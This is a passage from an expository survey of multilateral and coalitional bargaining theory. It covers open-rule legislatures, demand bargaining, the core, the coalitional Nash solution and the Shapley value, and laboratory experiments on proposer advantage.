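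An open rule raises the share a proposer must offer for a vote, because the member who amends a proposal can take over the proposer's position. It also delays agreement. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, analyse a simpler game in which an amendment replaces the proposal automatically, and then show that their main results carry over. For three players with a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas lead to a proposal of (0.621, 0.379, 0), compared with (0.7, 0.3, 0) under the closed rule. The partner gets 0.379 because amending the proposal would be worth that much to them. The third player has an even chance of being the one to respond, and would amend the proposal. This risk lowers the first proposer's expected payoff to 0.421 and delays agreement by one round on average.

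Baron and Ferejohn assumed that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also second it. Britz and Gersbach point out that these are different decisions. A member who has the chance to amend a proposal may prefer to do so rather than second it. But if someone else has already seconded it, voting it down would mean starting again without any special position, so the same member may prefer to vote for it.

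A proposer can therefore offer a large share to a few members, who will second the proposal, and a smaller share to others, who will only vote for it. Each additional member who would second the proposal makes an amendment less likely but leaves the proposer with less. When the players are patient, the best number of seconders is close to the square root of n. The table gives the results for 51 members.

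| Discount factor | Rule | Proposer asks for | Members who would second | Average delay (rounds) | Expected value of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Closed | 0.755 | not needed | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Open | 0.471 | 10 | 4 | 0.333 |
| Close to 1 | Closed | 0.510 | not needed | 0 | 1 |
| Close to 1 | Open | 0.269 | 7 | 6.14 | 1 |

In the last row, the proposer offers seven members 0.054 each, another 18 members 0.020 each, and the other 25 nothing. In Baron and Ferejohn's analysis, 25 members would be willing to second the proposal, and the average delay would be one round. When the discount factor is 0.5, the delay reduces payoffs so much that even the members who are not proposing expect slightly more under the closed rule, 0.0049 instead of 0.0047.

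These figures come from one family of stationary equilibria, in which an amender takes the proposer's share and reshuffles the other shares at random. Britz and Gersbach don't rule out other equilibria. Their general point about seconding and voting doesn't depend on using this family, and it is a good reason to doubt the earlier prediction of short delays.

Amendments constrain the first proposer less if everyone knows in advance who will be able to make them. Ali and colleagues show that the first proposer and the first potential amender then split the pie as in Rubinstein's two-player game, and everyone else gets nothing.

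Ali and colleagues suggest a stricter procedure, in which several members, say k, must second a proposal before it comes to a vote. The proposer then keeps 1/(1 + kδ). When everyone else must second the proposal, each member in effect regains a veto, and the division is the same as under unanimity when the first player to refuse proposes next.

Many legislatures, including the US House of Representatives, accept only amendments that are closely related to the original proposal. This rule can undo the benefit of the stricter procedure. Suppose an amendment may change the members' shares by at most 0.1 in total, counting both gains and losses. An amender can then take at most 0.05 from the proposer, and in one equilibrium the first proposer gets 0.95, even if everyone else must second the proposal.

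### Stating demands in turn

In all these games, the proposer decides what everyone gets. In Morelli's *Demand Competition and Policy Compromise in Legislative Bargaining*, the parties instead speak in turn, and each asks only for its own share. As soon as the demands of some majority add up to no more than the pie, the party that has just spoken can form a government with the other members of that majority, and each gets what it asked for.

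With three equal parties, one round and no discounting, the first party can't get more than half. If it asks for 0.7, the second party could join it and get 0.3, but would do better to ask for slightly less than 0.7, because the third party would then choose the second as its partner. If the first party asks for 0.5, the second can do no better than join it. The division is (½, ½, 0), so the first party has no advantage over its partner, whereas the Baron–Ferejohn proposer would get ⅔, also without discounting.

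Morelli's main result was that the members of the winning coalition always divide the pie in proportion to their voting strength, whatever order the parties speak in. *Demand Commitment in Legislative Bargaining* (Montero and Vidal-Puga, 2007) gives a counterexample in which the first party, which chooses the order in Morelli's model, can use that choice to take everything.

Party A has three votes, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each. A majority needs five. If A speaks first, it can choose the order A, D, E, B, C and ask for the whole pie. D can get a share only by joining B and C, who need one more vote. But if D asks for a positive share, E can ask for less, and B and C will choose E instead. If D asks for nothing, E can't get a positive share either, because B and C would prefer D. Neither can gain by holding out, so they join A and get nothing. If the three had split the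 pie in proportion to their votes, A would have received 0.6 and D and E 0.2 each.

The first party doesn't have to be large. If D, which has one vote out of nine, speaks first, it can choose the order D, B, C, A, E and ask for everything. B and C then compete to join A, which needs only one of them, and they end up supporting D.

Morelli had argued that a greedy demand would fail because the others could form a majority without the greedy party. Such a majority always exists, but the first party can prevent it from forming by choosing an order in which that majority's members undercut each other first. The first party can do this only if it controls the order. In *Demand Bargaining and Proportional Payoffs in Legislatures* (Montero and Vidal-Puga, 2006), the parties must speak in decreasing order of size, and for games like this one, shares proportional to votes are the only subgame perfect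 outcome. A and B then form the majority, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

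## When smaller groups can make their own deal

Under majority rule, any majority can divide the whole pie. In other negotiations, a smaller group can often make a deal without the rest, but a less valuable one. Suppose players 1 and 2 can make 0.8 together and all three can make 1. Nobody can make anything alone, and player 3 can make nothing with only one of the others. If only the full group could make a deal, the Nash solution would give each player a third. Players 1 and 2 would refuse this split because it gives them a total of 0.667, and they can share 0.8 without player 3.

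Game theorists call any group of players a coalition, and describe a negotiation like this with a characteristic function v, which gives the amount each coalition can make on its own. In the example, v(123) is 1, v(12) is 0.8, and every other coalition is worth zero. A coalition's members can divide its value however they like.

### Limits on the division

A coalition blocks a division if it could give all its members more on its own. The core is the set of divisions of the full group's value that no coalition can block. In the example, the core contains every division that gives players 1 and 2 at least 0.8 between them, so player 3 gets at most 0.2. Even (1, 0, 0) is in the core, because player 2 can't earn anything without player 1's agreement.

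The core can also be empty. If every pair could make 0.8, each pair would demand at least that much. The three demands add up to 2.4 but count each player twice, so the players would need 1.2 in total. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain the general condition by giving each player one unit of time to divide among coalitions. If each of the three pairs meets half the time, together they make 1.2, which is more than the full group makes. The core is non-empty exactly when no such division of time produces more than the full group does.

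*The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) defines the solution as the core division with the largest product of payoffs. In the example this is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If players 1 and 2 could make only 0.6, the solution would be a third each, since that already gives them 0.667 together. The pair's option therefore works like an outside option in two-player bargaining. It sets a minimum for their joint payoff and has no effect if they would get more than that anyway.

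Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, derive this rule from axioms. They adapt Nash's axioms and add one about continuity and a new one for coalitions. Suppose only two divisions are possible, no coalition can block either, and the solution allows both. The new axiom requires that there be some way to scale up the payoffs in both divisions by the same factors, without changing the coalitions' options, so that the first division is still a solution. Vohra and Ray consider this axiom natural and weak, but it is harder to judge than Nash's because few people have intuitions about such a change. Together, the axioms imply that the solution maximises a weighted product of gains over the divisions that no coalition can block. The weights are equal if the rule treats players symmetrically.

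In this version, players 1 and 2 can threaten to divide their 0.8 in any way. Vohra and Ray also consider coalitions that must follow the same rule as the full group. Players 1 and 2 would then split 0.8 equally, so they could block a division only if it gave both of them less than 0.4. The product of the three players' payoffs is now largest at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). In the first of these, player 2 would like to leave with player 1 but can't promise player 1 more than 0.4. This restriction can also produce an efficient outcome when the core is empty. For example, if every pair can make 0.8, the solutions are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and its rearrangements.

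### What each player adds

The Shapley value is based on players' contributions rather than their threats. If players join a group one at a time and each is paid the value they add to it, a player's Shapley value is their average payment over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
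| 2, 1, 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7/15 | 7/15 | 1/15 |

Under the Shapley value, player 3 gets only 0.067, a third of what the coalitional Nash solution gives. In this example, the Shapley value gives the same division as treating (0.4, 0.4, 0) as the disagreement point and splitting the remaining 0.2 equally. The coalitional Nash solution instead uses what players 1 and 2 can get without player 3 only as a floor on their combined share. For two players, whether a payoff served as a floor or as a disagreement payoff depended on what happens when talks fail, and the strategic models of coalitions lead to a similar conclusion.

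### When the first to refuse proposes next

*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) extends Rubinstein's game to coalitions. A proposer names a coalition and a division of its value, and the other members reply in a fixed order. If all accept, they leave with their shares and the remaining players continue bargaining. The first member to refuse makes the next proposal, as in one of the unanimity games above.

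Suppose players 1 and 2 each propose a deal that leaves out player 3. They then divide 0.8 as in the two-player game, so the proposer gets 0.8/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ times as much. With a discount factor of 0.9, these shares are 0.421 and 0.379. Player 3 can propose a deal for all three, offer the others 0.379 each and keep 0.242. Refusing an offer is therefore worth 0.218 to player 3 today. Including player 3 would add only 0.2 to the pie, so players 1 and 2 leave player 3 out.

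If player 1 or 2 opens the talks, the pair forms and 0.2 is lost. If player 3 opens, all three agree and the division is (0.379, 0.379, 0.242). The pair forms whenever one of its members opens and δ is above ⅓. As δ approaches 1, the outcomes approach (0.4, 0.4, 0) when player 1 or 2 opens and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) when player 3 does. Greater patience doesn't prevent the loss, because player 3 always requires slightly more than the 0.2 gained by including them. If every pair could make 0.8, a pair would form no matter who opened.

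This matches two of Chatterjee and colleagues' general results. In some games, wasteful small coalitions form under some or all proposer orders. When a stationary equilibrium is efficient, however, its payoffs approach a point in the core as δ approaches 1. Strictly convex games, in which a player always adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, have an efficient equilibrium when players are patient. Its payoffs approach the allocation that Dutta and Ray proposed in 1989, which makes payoffs as equal as the coalitions' options allow.

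The players may also delay agreement. Suppose there are four players, and any two of players 2, 3 and 4 can make 1, while player 1 can make 0.5 with any one of them. Larger groups can do no better than split into such pairs. With a discount factor of 0.9, players 2, 3 and 4 won't accept less than 0.474, because any of them could refuse and then make a deal with another. Player 1 would keep 0.026 from a deal with one of them and 0.079 from a deal with all three. Player 1 does better by making an offer that will be refused and letting two of the others pair up. Player 1 can then bargain over 0.5 with the remaining player, which is worth about 0.2 to player 1 today.

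### Drawing lots for the proposer

In *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, Okada (1996) replaces the fixed rule for choosing the proposer with a fair lottery in every round, which eliminates delay. The players' expected payoffs from the next round add up to at most the full group's value, so their discounted payoffs add up to at most δ times that value. A proposer can therefore always offer everyone else in the full group more than they would get by refusing, and still do better than by waiting. The argument fails when the first to refuse proposes next, because each responder then compares the offer with what they would get as proposer, and these amounts can add up to almost the whole value or more.

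Under the lottery, some players may be left out of the deal. Okada found that, for high δ, all the players join only if the full group has the highest value per head. In the example, the pair makes 0.4 a head and the full group only 0.333. If all three always joined, each would expect a third, and with a discount factor of 0.9 player 3 would need 0.3 to agree. Player 3 adds only 0.2 to the total, so players 1 and 2 would prefer to leave player 3 out. But if they always did that, player 3 would expect only 0.105 and would agree for 0.094, so they would want player 3 in. In equilibrium, they include player 3 just often enough that player 3 needs exactly 0.2 to agree.

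*The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada, 2012) gives the payoffs for all such games when the three players are equally likely to propose. In the example, if the discount factor δ is above 0.6, players 1 and 2 each expect 0.8/(3 − δ) and player 3 expects 0.2/δ. When δ is 0.9, these payoffs are 0.381, 0.381 and 0.222, and players 1 and 2 leave player 3 out about 8% of the time. When δ is 0.99, they do so about 1% of the time. As δ approaches 1, the payoffs approach (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the coalitional Nash solution.

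Under the lottery, player 3 will accept a smaller share when the others leave player 3 out more often. Under the fixed rule, the share player 3 will accept doesn't fall, because player 3 can always refuse an offer and make the next one. The waste therefore disappears only under the lottery.

Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, treats the two models as special cases of one rule, under which the next proposer's chances depend on who refused. Suppose each of the three players has a chance p of proposing after refusing. His condition for everyone to propose the full group in the example reduces to

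δ ≤ 1 / (1 + 2p).

The limit is ⅓ under the fixed rule (p = 1), 0.6 under a fair lottery (p = ⅓) and 0.833 when p = 0.1. Giving those who refuse less chance to propose makes it easier to include everyone, because the proposer can win each player's agreement with a smaller share. As δ approaches 1, however, the condition becomes the comparison of values per head, whatever the size of p. Kawamori considers only equilibria in which players don't randomise, so this test doesn't show that the lottery's waste shrinks to zero in the example.

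### Lotteries and the Nash product

Compte and Jehiel prove the general version of this limit for a game with a fair lottery in which only one coalition can form. If an efficient stationary equilibrium exists as the players become more patient, its payoffs must be those of the coalitional Nash solution. A non-empty core doesn't guarantee such an equilibrium.

With three players and a fair lottery, the waste shrinks to zero as the discount factor δ approaches 1. Okada's proof uses a central player, someone whom every other player includes in their equilibrium proposals. If E is what a proposer keeps above their own continuation value, a central player expects E/(3(1 − δ)). This can't exceed the pie, so E shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. The waste is never larger than E, because otherwise the proposer would do better to include everyone. In the example, players 1 and 2 are central, and with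 a discount factor of 0.9, E is 0.114 and the average waste is 0.016.

With four players there may be no central player. Suppose any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can make 0.62, all three together can make no more, and all four players can make 1. The core contains (0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.07), which is also the coalitional Nash solution. For the full group to form almost always, player 4's expected payoff would have to fall to 0.07. The other players can lower it only by leaving player 4 out, but every pair they form also leaves out one of the three. As δ approaches 1, a pair still forms about 13% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The expected payoffs approach (0.285, 0.285, 0.285, 0.095), and the players lose a twentieth of the pie on average.

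Giving players unequal chances of proposing can remove the waste. In the three-player example, if players 1, 2 and 3 propose with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, everyone joins at once for any δ and the expected payoffs equal these probabilities. The same holds for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, or any others that form a core division. *Noncooperative selection of the core* (2002) shows that in games with a non-empty core, each core division is the unique stationary payoff for some choice of proposal probabilities. Okada (2011), in *Coalitional bargaining games with random proposers*, also lets players differ in patience and finds that an efficient equilibrium is a weighted Nash solution that lies in the core.

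The players' chances in the lottery therefore act as bargaining weights, as under unanimity, but only within limits. If a split in proportion to those chances would give the pair less than it could get from its own deal, as an equal split does in the example, the expected payoffs shift from that split towards the core.

### When a refused proposer may have to leave

*Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) changes what happens after a refusal. A fair lottery picks a proposer, who must make an offer to everyone still in the game. If anyone refuses, there is some probability, say 0.9, that all the players stay for another round. Otherwise the proposer drops out with nothing and the others start again.

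In the example, if player 3 drops out, players 1 and 2 expect 0.4 each from the remaining game. If player 1 or 2 drops out, the remaining players can earn nothing. Player 3 must therefore offer more than the others do to get a deal.

| Proposer | Player 1's share | Player 2's share | Player 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Player 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Player 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
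| Average | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 |

The average is exactly the Shapley value. A proposer gets 90% of their own Shapley value plus 10% of what the full group would lose without them. That loss is 1 for player 1 and 0.2 for player 3. As the risk of dropping out disappears, all three proposals approach the Shapley value. If only the full group can make anything, the game leads to the Nash solution in the limit. When smaller groups matter and players have curved utility functions, it leads to the consistent value, a solution by Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a procedure in a certain class gives the Shapley value when players can transfer payoffs freely, it must give the consistent value in general.

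The result depends on which players a refusal puts at risk. If a refusal ended the talks for everybody, equal players would expect a third each. If the lottery after a breakdown were equally likely to remove any of the three, regardless of who had proposed, the expected payoffs would be (0.378, 0.378, 0.244), and players 1 and 2 would get less than 0.8 between them.

In this game, players 1 and 2 can't leave to make their own deal, and they earn their 0.8 only if player 3 drops out by accident. That possibility affects the division even when it doesn't happen, which is why the game produces the Shapley value. In Okada's model, the two players can leave whenever they like, so 0.8 is the least they will accept together. The choice between the Shapley value and the coalitional Nash solution therefore depends on whether small groups can sign a deal on their own. If they can, the Shapley value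 may be unstable. Suppose an employer can make 1 with either of two workers, and hiring both adds nothing. The Shapley value gives the employer ⅔ and each worker ⅙, so the employer and one worker get ⅚ together. They would reject this because they could make 1 without the other worker.

The models give the following divisions in the 0.8 example. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, δ is the probability that everyone stays after a refusal.

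| Procedure | δ = 0.9 | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First to refuse proposes next; player 1 opens | (0.421, 0.379, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| First to refuse proposes next; player 3 opens | (0.379, 0.379, 0.242) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| Fair lottery, average | (0.381, 0.381, 0.222) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| Fair lottery, refused proposer may drop out, average | (0.467, 0.467, 0.067) | (0.467, 0.467, 0.067) |

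### Who gains from proposing

Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, compares the fixed rule, under which the first player to refuse an offer proposes next, with random choice of the proposer. She finds that random choice tends to give the proposer a large advantage, while the fixed rule tends to favour the responders.

The two rules give very different results for the employer with two possible workers. With a discount factor of 0.9, an employer who goes first under the fixed rule offers one worker 0.474 and keeps 0.526. The worker can hold out for this much because whoever refuses makes the next offer, and the other worker has no chance to step in. Under the lottery, a worker who refuses might lose the job to the other, so the employer offers 0.12 and keeps 0.88. As the players become more patient, the employer's share approaches ½ under the fixed rule and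 1 under the lottery.

The proposer's advantage depends on having another possible partner. In the 0.8 example, player 1 gets 0.457 as proposer under the lottery and 0.421 under the fixed rule. Both figures approach 0.4 as the discount factor approaches 1, because players 1 and 2 need each other. If any two of three equal players can make the whole pie, the lottery is the Baron–Ferejohn game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.7 under the lottery and 0.526 under the fixed rule.

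The better rule for describing a labour market depends on whether a worker who turns down an offer can make a counteroffer before the employer calls someone else. The lottery seems closer to hiring with many applicants, and the fixed rule seems closer to talks with one person at a time. Okada's 2011 article applies the lottery to wage bargaining with several workers and finds that involuntary unemployment can occur in equilibrium, another form of the wasteful small coalition.

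Montero finds that neither procedure is more efficient in general. In symmetric games where only one coalition forms and it doesn't affect outsiders, the lottery is at least as efficient as the fixed rule.

Her model also covers coalitions that affect outsiders. In one of her examples, three players on their own get 3 each. Any two who merge get 7 between them, and the third then gets nothing. If all three merge, they get 8. A pair gains 1 by merging, but the outsider loses 3, so the total falls from 9 to 7. For most of her results, she assumes that coalitions never reduce their own combined payoff by merging while the rest stay as they are. This excludes the example, where a merger of all three lowers their payoff from 9 to 8, but still allows mergers that harm outsiders. The players then agree immediately under the lottery, but the coalitions that form may still be inefficient. If the full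 group forms at once, the expected payoffs lie in the core of a game that gives each coalition what it would earn in equilibrium.

### Are the payoffs unique?

All of these are stationary equilibria, and a game may have more than one. Montero gives symmetric games with several equilibria, including some in which identical players expect different payoffs. In her game, the players who remain after a coalition leaves keep bargaining, so current payoffs depend on what players expect to happen later.

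Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, studies the simpler case in which the game ends once one coalition forms. Players can differ in patience and in their chances of proposing, adding someone to a coalition may reduce its value, and a proposer may pass. Even in this case, the equilibrium payoffs may not be unique.

One of his examples relies on delay. If a player whose presence makes coalitions less valuable often passes when chosen to propose, the others receive their continuation values more often and so expect more. Recruiting them then takes larger offers, which makes passing more attractive. Proposing every time can be just as consistent, because the others then expect less and accept smaller offers. Another example has three players, no delay, and coalitions whose value always rises when someone joins.

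Evdokimov then proves that the expected payoffs are unique under two conditions. In every equilibrium, each proposer must strictly prefer making a deal to passing, and the coalitions' values must satisfy M♮-concavity. M♮-concavity is equivalent to gross substitutes, which means that if one partner demands more, a proposer doesn't drop another whose demand hasn't changed. It can fail when partners are complements, such as a left-glove maker and a right-glove maker. The 0.8 example meets both conditions if one treats the coalitions that make nothing as unable to form. When any two of three players can make a deal, the payoffs are unique for any coalition values, as long as nobody ever wants to pass. The theorem also covers Eraslan's uniqueness result for majority voting over a fixed pie.

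Under these conditions, one can also predict the effect of changing the game. If a player becomes more productive by the same amount in every coalition, that player's continuation value rises, but by no more than the increase in productivity. In the example, if δ is 0.9 and player 3 adds 0.25 to the pair instead of 0.2, the price of player 3's vote rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so player 3 captures the whole gain. Becoming more patient never lowers a player's continuation value. Without uniqueness, one would first have to say which equilibrium the players were in before and after the change. Evdokimov's applications are joint ventures with coordination costs and governments in which parties supply expert ministers.

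### Deals that can be reopened

The waste in these models depends on small deals being final. After players 1 and 2 leave with 0.8, they could still gain by bringing in player 3. Ray and Vohra (2013) write in their survey, *Coalition Formation*, that renegotiation can restore efficiency under certain conditions when coalitions don't affect outsiders, but not in general. Montero assumes that coalitions can't grow, perhaps because forming one involves costs that the members can't recover.

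Reopening the deal would also change the division. If players 1 and 2 sign first and then bargain with player 3 over the extra 0.2, their 0.8 changes from a threat to a payoff they keep if the new talks fail. If the pair and player 3 split the extra equally, the final shares are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Player 3 gets half as much as in the coalitional Nash solution, so players 1 and 2 have a reason to sign early even if they expect to include player 3 eventually.

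Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies players who can keep signing and cancelling agreements, with later agreements built on top of earlier ones. His model specifies no bargaining protocol, because real protocols are rarely observable and predictions are sensitive to them. Each signatory of a new agreement gets a positive share of the surplus it creates, measured against what they would have without it. Once an agreement covers everyone, the players never cancel it, however patient they are. Three players always reach such an agreement. With four or more, the only way they could fail to reach one is by forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. Heitzig shows that this can't happen on a regular schedule, but leaves open whether it can happen at random.

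## How much proposers gain in laboratories and legislatures

Game theorists began testing these predictions soon after Rubinstein published his model in 1982. The early experiments had two players and a known last round. Experimenters made delay costly by shrinking the sum of money after each refusal, so they could use backward induction to calculate an exact opening offer and compare it with the offers people made.

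### Two players and a shrinking pie

In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had pairs of students bargain over 100 pence. If player 2 refused player 1's proposal, the sum fell to 25 pence and player 2 made a final proposal. Player 2 could expect about 25 pence from refusing, so player 1 should have kept about 75. The most common opening proposal was an equal split. The students who had been player 2 then played a second game as player 1, and their most common demand was just below 75 pence.

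According to Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness*, Binmore and his co-authors thought that people begin with an equal split because it is an obvious compromise, and abandon it once they understand the game. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz ran similar games for higher stakes and concluded the opposite, that the equilibrium fails whenever people find its shares unacceptable.

In 1988, Janet Neelin, Hugo Sonnenschein and Matthew Spiegel compared games of different lengths. They chose the sums so that player 1 should offer $1.25 out of $5.00 in every game.

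| Rounds | Sum available in each round | Equilibrium offer | Commonest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00, $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $5.00, $2.50, $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $5.00, $1.70, $0.58, $0.20, $0.07 | $1.25 | $1.70 |

In each game, the most common offer was the whole sum available in round 2. Player 1 seems to have looked one round ahead and treated round 2 as the last. Looking one round ahead is enough to find the equilibrium of a two-round game, which may be why Binmore's students came close to it. The five-round game is the most informative, because its most common offer, $1.70, is neither the equilibrium offer nor half the pie.

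*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) used the three-round game to separate poor foresight from concern about the other player. Subjects had to look up the sums on a computer display, which recorded what they looked at. Most did not look at the rounds in the order that backward induction requires, and they offered $2.11 on average. When they knew they were facing a robot programmed to play the equilibrium, they offered $1.84. After a lesson in backward induction, they offered the robot $1.22.

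Subjects have no reason to be generous to a robot or to fear that it will refuse out of spite, so the fall in offers from $2.11 to $1.84 is a rough measure of those motives. The lesson lowered offers further, from $1.84 to $1.22. By this measure, limited foresight explains about 70% of the total fall, although subjects may also have inferred from the lesson what the experimenters hoped to see. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers were halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

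Foresight can't fully explain how people bargain. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that player 1 had an advantage whether or not the equilibrium predicted one. They also found that people who refused an offer often then asked for less than they had turned down. For example, someone might refuse $4 out of $10 and then, when only $6 was left, ask for $3.50. A person who cared only about money would have taken the $4.

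### When the talks have no last round

Experiments without a last round have produced both the worst and the best results for Rubinstein's theory. In a 1990 experiment that Zwick and Mak describe, Eythan Weg and others varied the two players' discount factors. Under the theory, player 1's share should have been 91% when the factors were 0.90 for player 1 and 0.50 for player 2, 60% when both were 0.67, and 18% when they were 0.50 and 0.90. Player 1's average final shares ranked in the opposite order.

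A simple explanation is that players tried to equalise their earnings after discounting. Suppose they agree in round 2 and player 1 is the patient one. Player 1's share x is then worth 0.9x, and player 2's share is worth 0.5(1 − x). These amounts are equal when x is 0.357. If player 2 is the patient one, x is 0.643. Equalising earnings after a delay therefore means giving the larger share to the player whose money loses value faster.

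A companion experiment replaced the discount factors with a fixed cost per round. The pie was 30 Israeli shekels, and each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. With experience, the low-cost players got roughly what the theory predicts, which is the whole pie if they move first.

Weg and Zwick found that an empty threat can undo this result. Two players divided $20, and each round cost one of them $2.00 and the other $0.10. In some games, a player could also quit, which left both with only their costs so far. This option made a difference even though quitting is never worthwhile. By the third time that low-cost players opened a game, they got at least 80% of the $20 in 59% of games without the option and in none with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

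Zwick and Mak suggest that how fully people exploit an advantage depends on its source. This fits the results but doesn't predict which advantages people will use. One plausible reason the source matters is that it is easier to see that a round costs one player 20 times as much as the other than to work out the effect of two discount factors. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which also used unequal discount factors, found that learning, rational calculation and a reluctance to accept unequal offers all affected the outcome.

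### Does it help to know who proposes next?

With three players and majority voting, the equilibrium gives the first proposer everything if everyone knows who will propose next. Agranov and colleagues tested this prediction with students at Caltech, who tend to be unusually good at mathematics, and at the University of California, Irvine. The students played 15 or 20 games, each in a new random group, and the main results come from the second half.

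In the three-round games, everyone got nothing if all three proposals failed. In one version, the players learned one round ahead who would propose next. In another, they learned only that one particular player would not propose next, and in a third they learned nothing in advance about the next proposer.

Players had fewer steps to reason through in the shorter games. In the two-round game, if both proposals failed, the two proposers got 5% of the prize each and the third player got 90%. A third proposer would choose a similar division, so the game is like a three-round game with the last step already solved. In the one-round game, two steps were already solved. If the proposal failed, the proposer and one responder got 5% each and the other responder got 90%. The table gives the average share that first proposers kept in proposals that passed.

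| Rounds | What players knew about the next proposer | Equilibrium share | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No next round | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Who it was | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Who it was | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | One person it was not: a responder | 0.92 | not run | 0.44 |
| 3 | One person it was not: the current proposer | 0.54 | not run | 0.43 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.67 | not run | 0.41 |

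The first proposer's share fell with each extra round, although the equilibrium share in the first three rows is almost the whole prize. In the three-round games, first proposers got less than half at Irvine and almost exactly half at Caltech. At Irvine, their share was less than two percentage points higher when the next proposer was known, while the theory predicts an increase of 33 points.

Agranov and colleagues varied this information only at Irvine, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Caltech students would have used it better. An earlier draft, *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* (2019), also covers games with no fixed last round. In those games, announcing the next proposer led people to more often include only one partner, and to choose the weaker one, but proposers' shares rose only slightly.

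### Why equal splits spread in longer games

In theory, a proposer should include only the weaker responder, the one who would get less if the proposal failed. The next table shows how often students did this. For the three-round games, it covers cases in which everyone knew which responder would propose next.

| Students | Rounds | Offers that included one partner | Of these, offers to the weaker one | Average share kept in offers to the weaker one | All offers that split equally among those included |
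|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1 | 86% | 100% | 77% | 15% |
| Caltech | 2 | 86% | 88% | 69% | 25% |
| Caltech | 3 | 77% | 75% | just over 50% | 60% |
| Irvine | 1 | 68% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Irvine | 2 | 74% | 35% | 56% | 51% |
| Irvine | 3 | 52% | 54% | just over 50% | 83% |

Many Irvine students misjudged the two-round game. The player who gets 90% if every proposal fails seems strong but has a weak bargaining position, like Carol in the example with Alice and Bob. Most Irvine proposers chose the other responder, who has a poor fallback but makes the next proposal. In three-round games, proposers did little better than chance at picking the weaker partner.

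Responders had similar trouble. In one-round games, those in a strong position were much more likely to vote no, and the inequality of a proposal had no measurable effect on votes. In the three-round games at Irvine, a responder's real strength did not affect their vote, but the inequality of the proposal did.

Proposers adapted well to these votes. Given how people voted, the most profitable demand at Caltech was 76% of the prize with one round, 69% with two and 53% with three. At Irvine it was 73%, 59% and 51%. Across the games, proposers earned between 77% and 95% of what the best proposal would have earned.

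Agranov and colleagues conclude that people turn to equal splits when they can't tell who is weak. Suppose a proposer thinks that a responder's minimum acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An offer of y to one partner then passes with probability y. If the proposer expects to get d after a refusal, the expected gain from making the offer is

(1 − y − d) × y,

which is largest when y is (1 − d)/2. A proposer who expects nothing from later rounds therefore offers half, and one who expects 0.2 keeps 0.6.

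The weak point of this explanation is d, the share a proposer expects after a refusal. A proposer who expects a third of the prize, the average share if a later proposal passes, should keep two thirds. To get an even split, Agranov and colleagues have to assume that complexity makes proposers pessimistic about later rounds or leads them to ignore those rounds. That is believable, but the experiment doesn't measure what proposers expected.

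Kindness is a less convincing explanation, because most students at both universities left one person out in the simplest games. But the games differed in fallback payoffs as well as in the number of rounds. Fallbacks were very unequal in the one- and two-round games and zero for everyone in the three-round games. Equal fallbacks may themselves suggest an equal split. The set of fallbacks was the same in the one- and two-round games, so the fall in proposers' shares between them is better evidence about complexity than the fall between two and three rounds.

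### What happens to a proposer who fails

Most voting experiments follow the Baron–Ferejohn model. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled data from all such majority-rule experiments up to 2018. Most agreements were immediate, the most common coalition was a bare majority, and proposers asked for more than they gave others. Experience and communication brought the results closer to the equilibrium.

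After a refusal, however, people punished the failed proposer and those who had voted for the proposal, so their behaviour wasn't stationary. Shaked's three-player equilibria, in which players also punish greedy proposers, are in this respect closer to what people do. Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers who expect retaliation may ask for less.

Kim tested this idea at Irvine using the rule that nobody may propose twice. Groups of three or seven voted by majority rule or unanimity, and the sum to be divided shrank by 20% after each rejected proposal. The ban on proposing twice makes retaliation easy to recognise, because under majority rule a failed proposer's vote should cost the next proposer almost nothing. Yet proposers often left failed proposers out of their coalitions.

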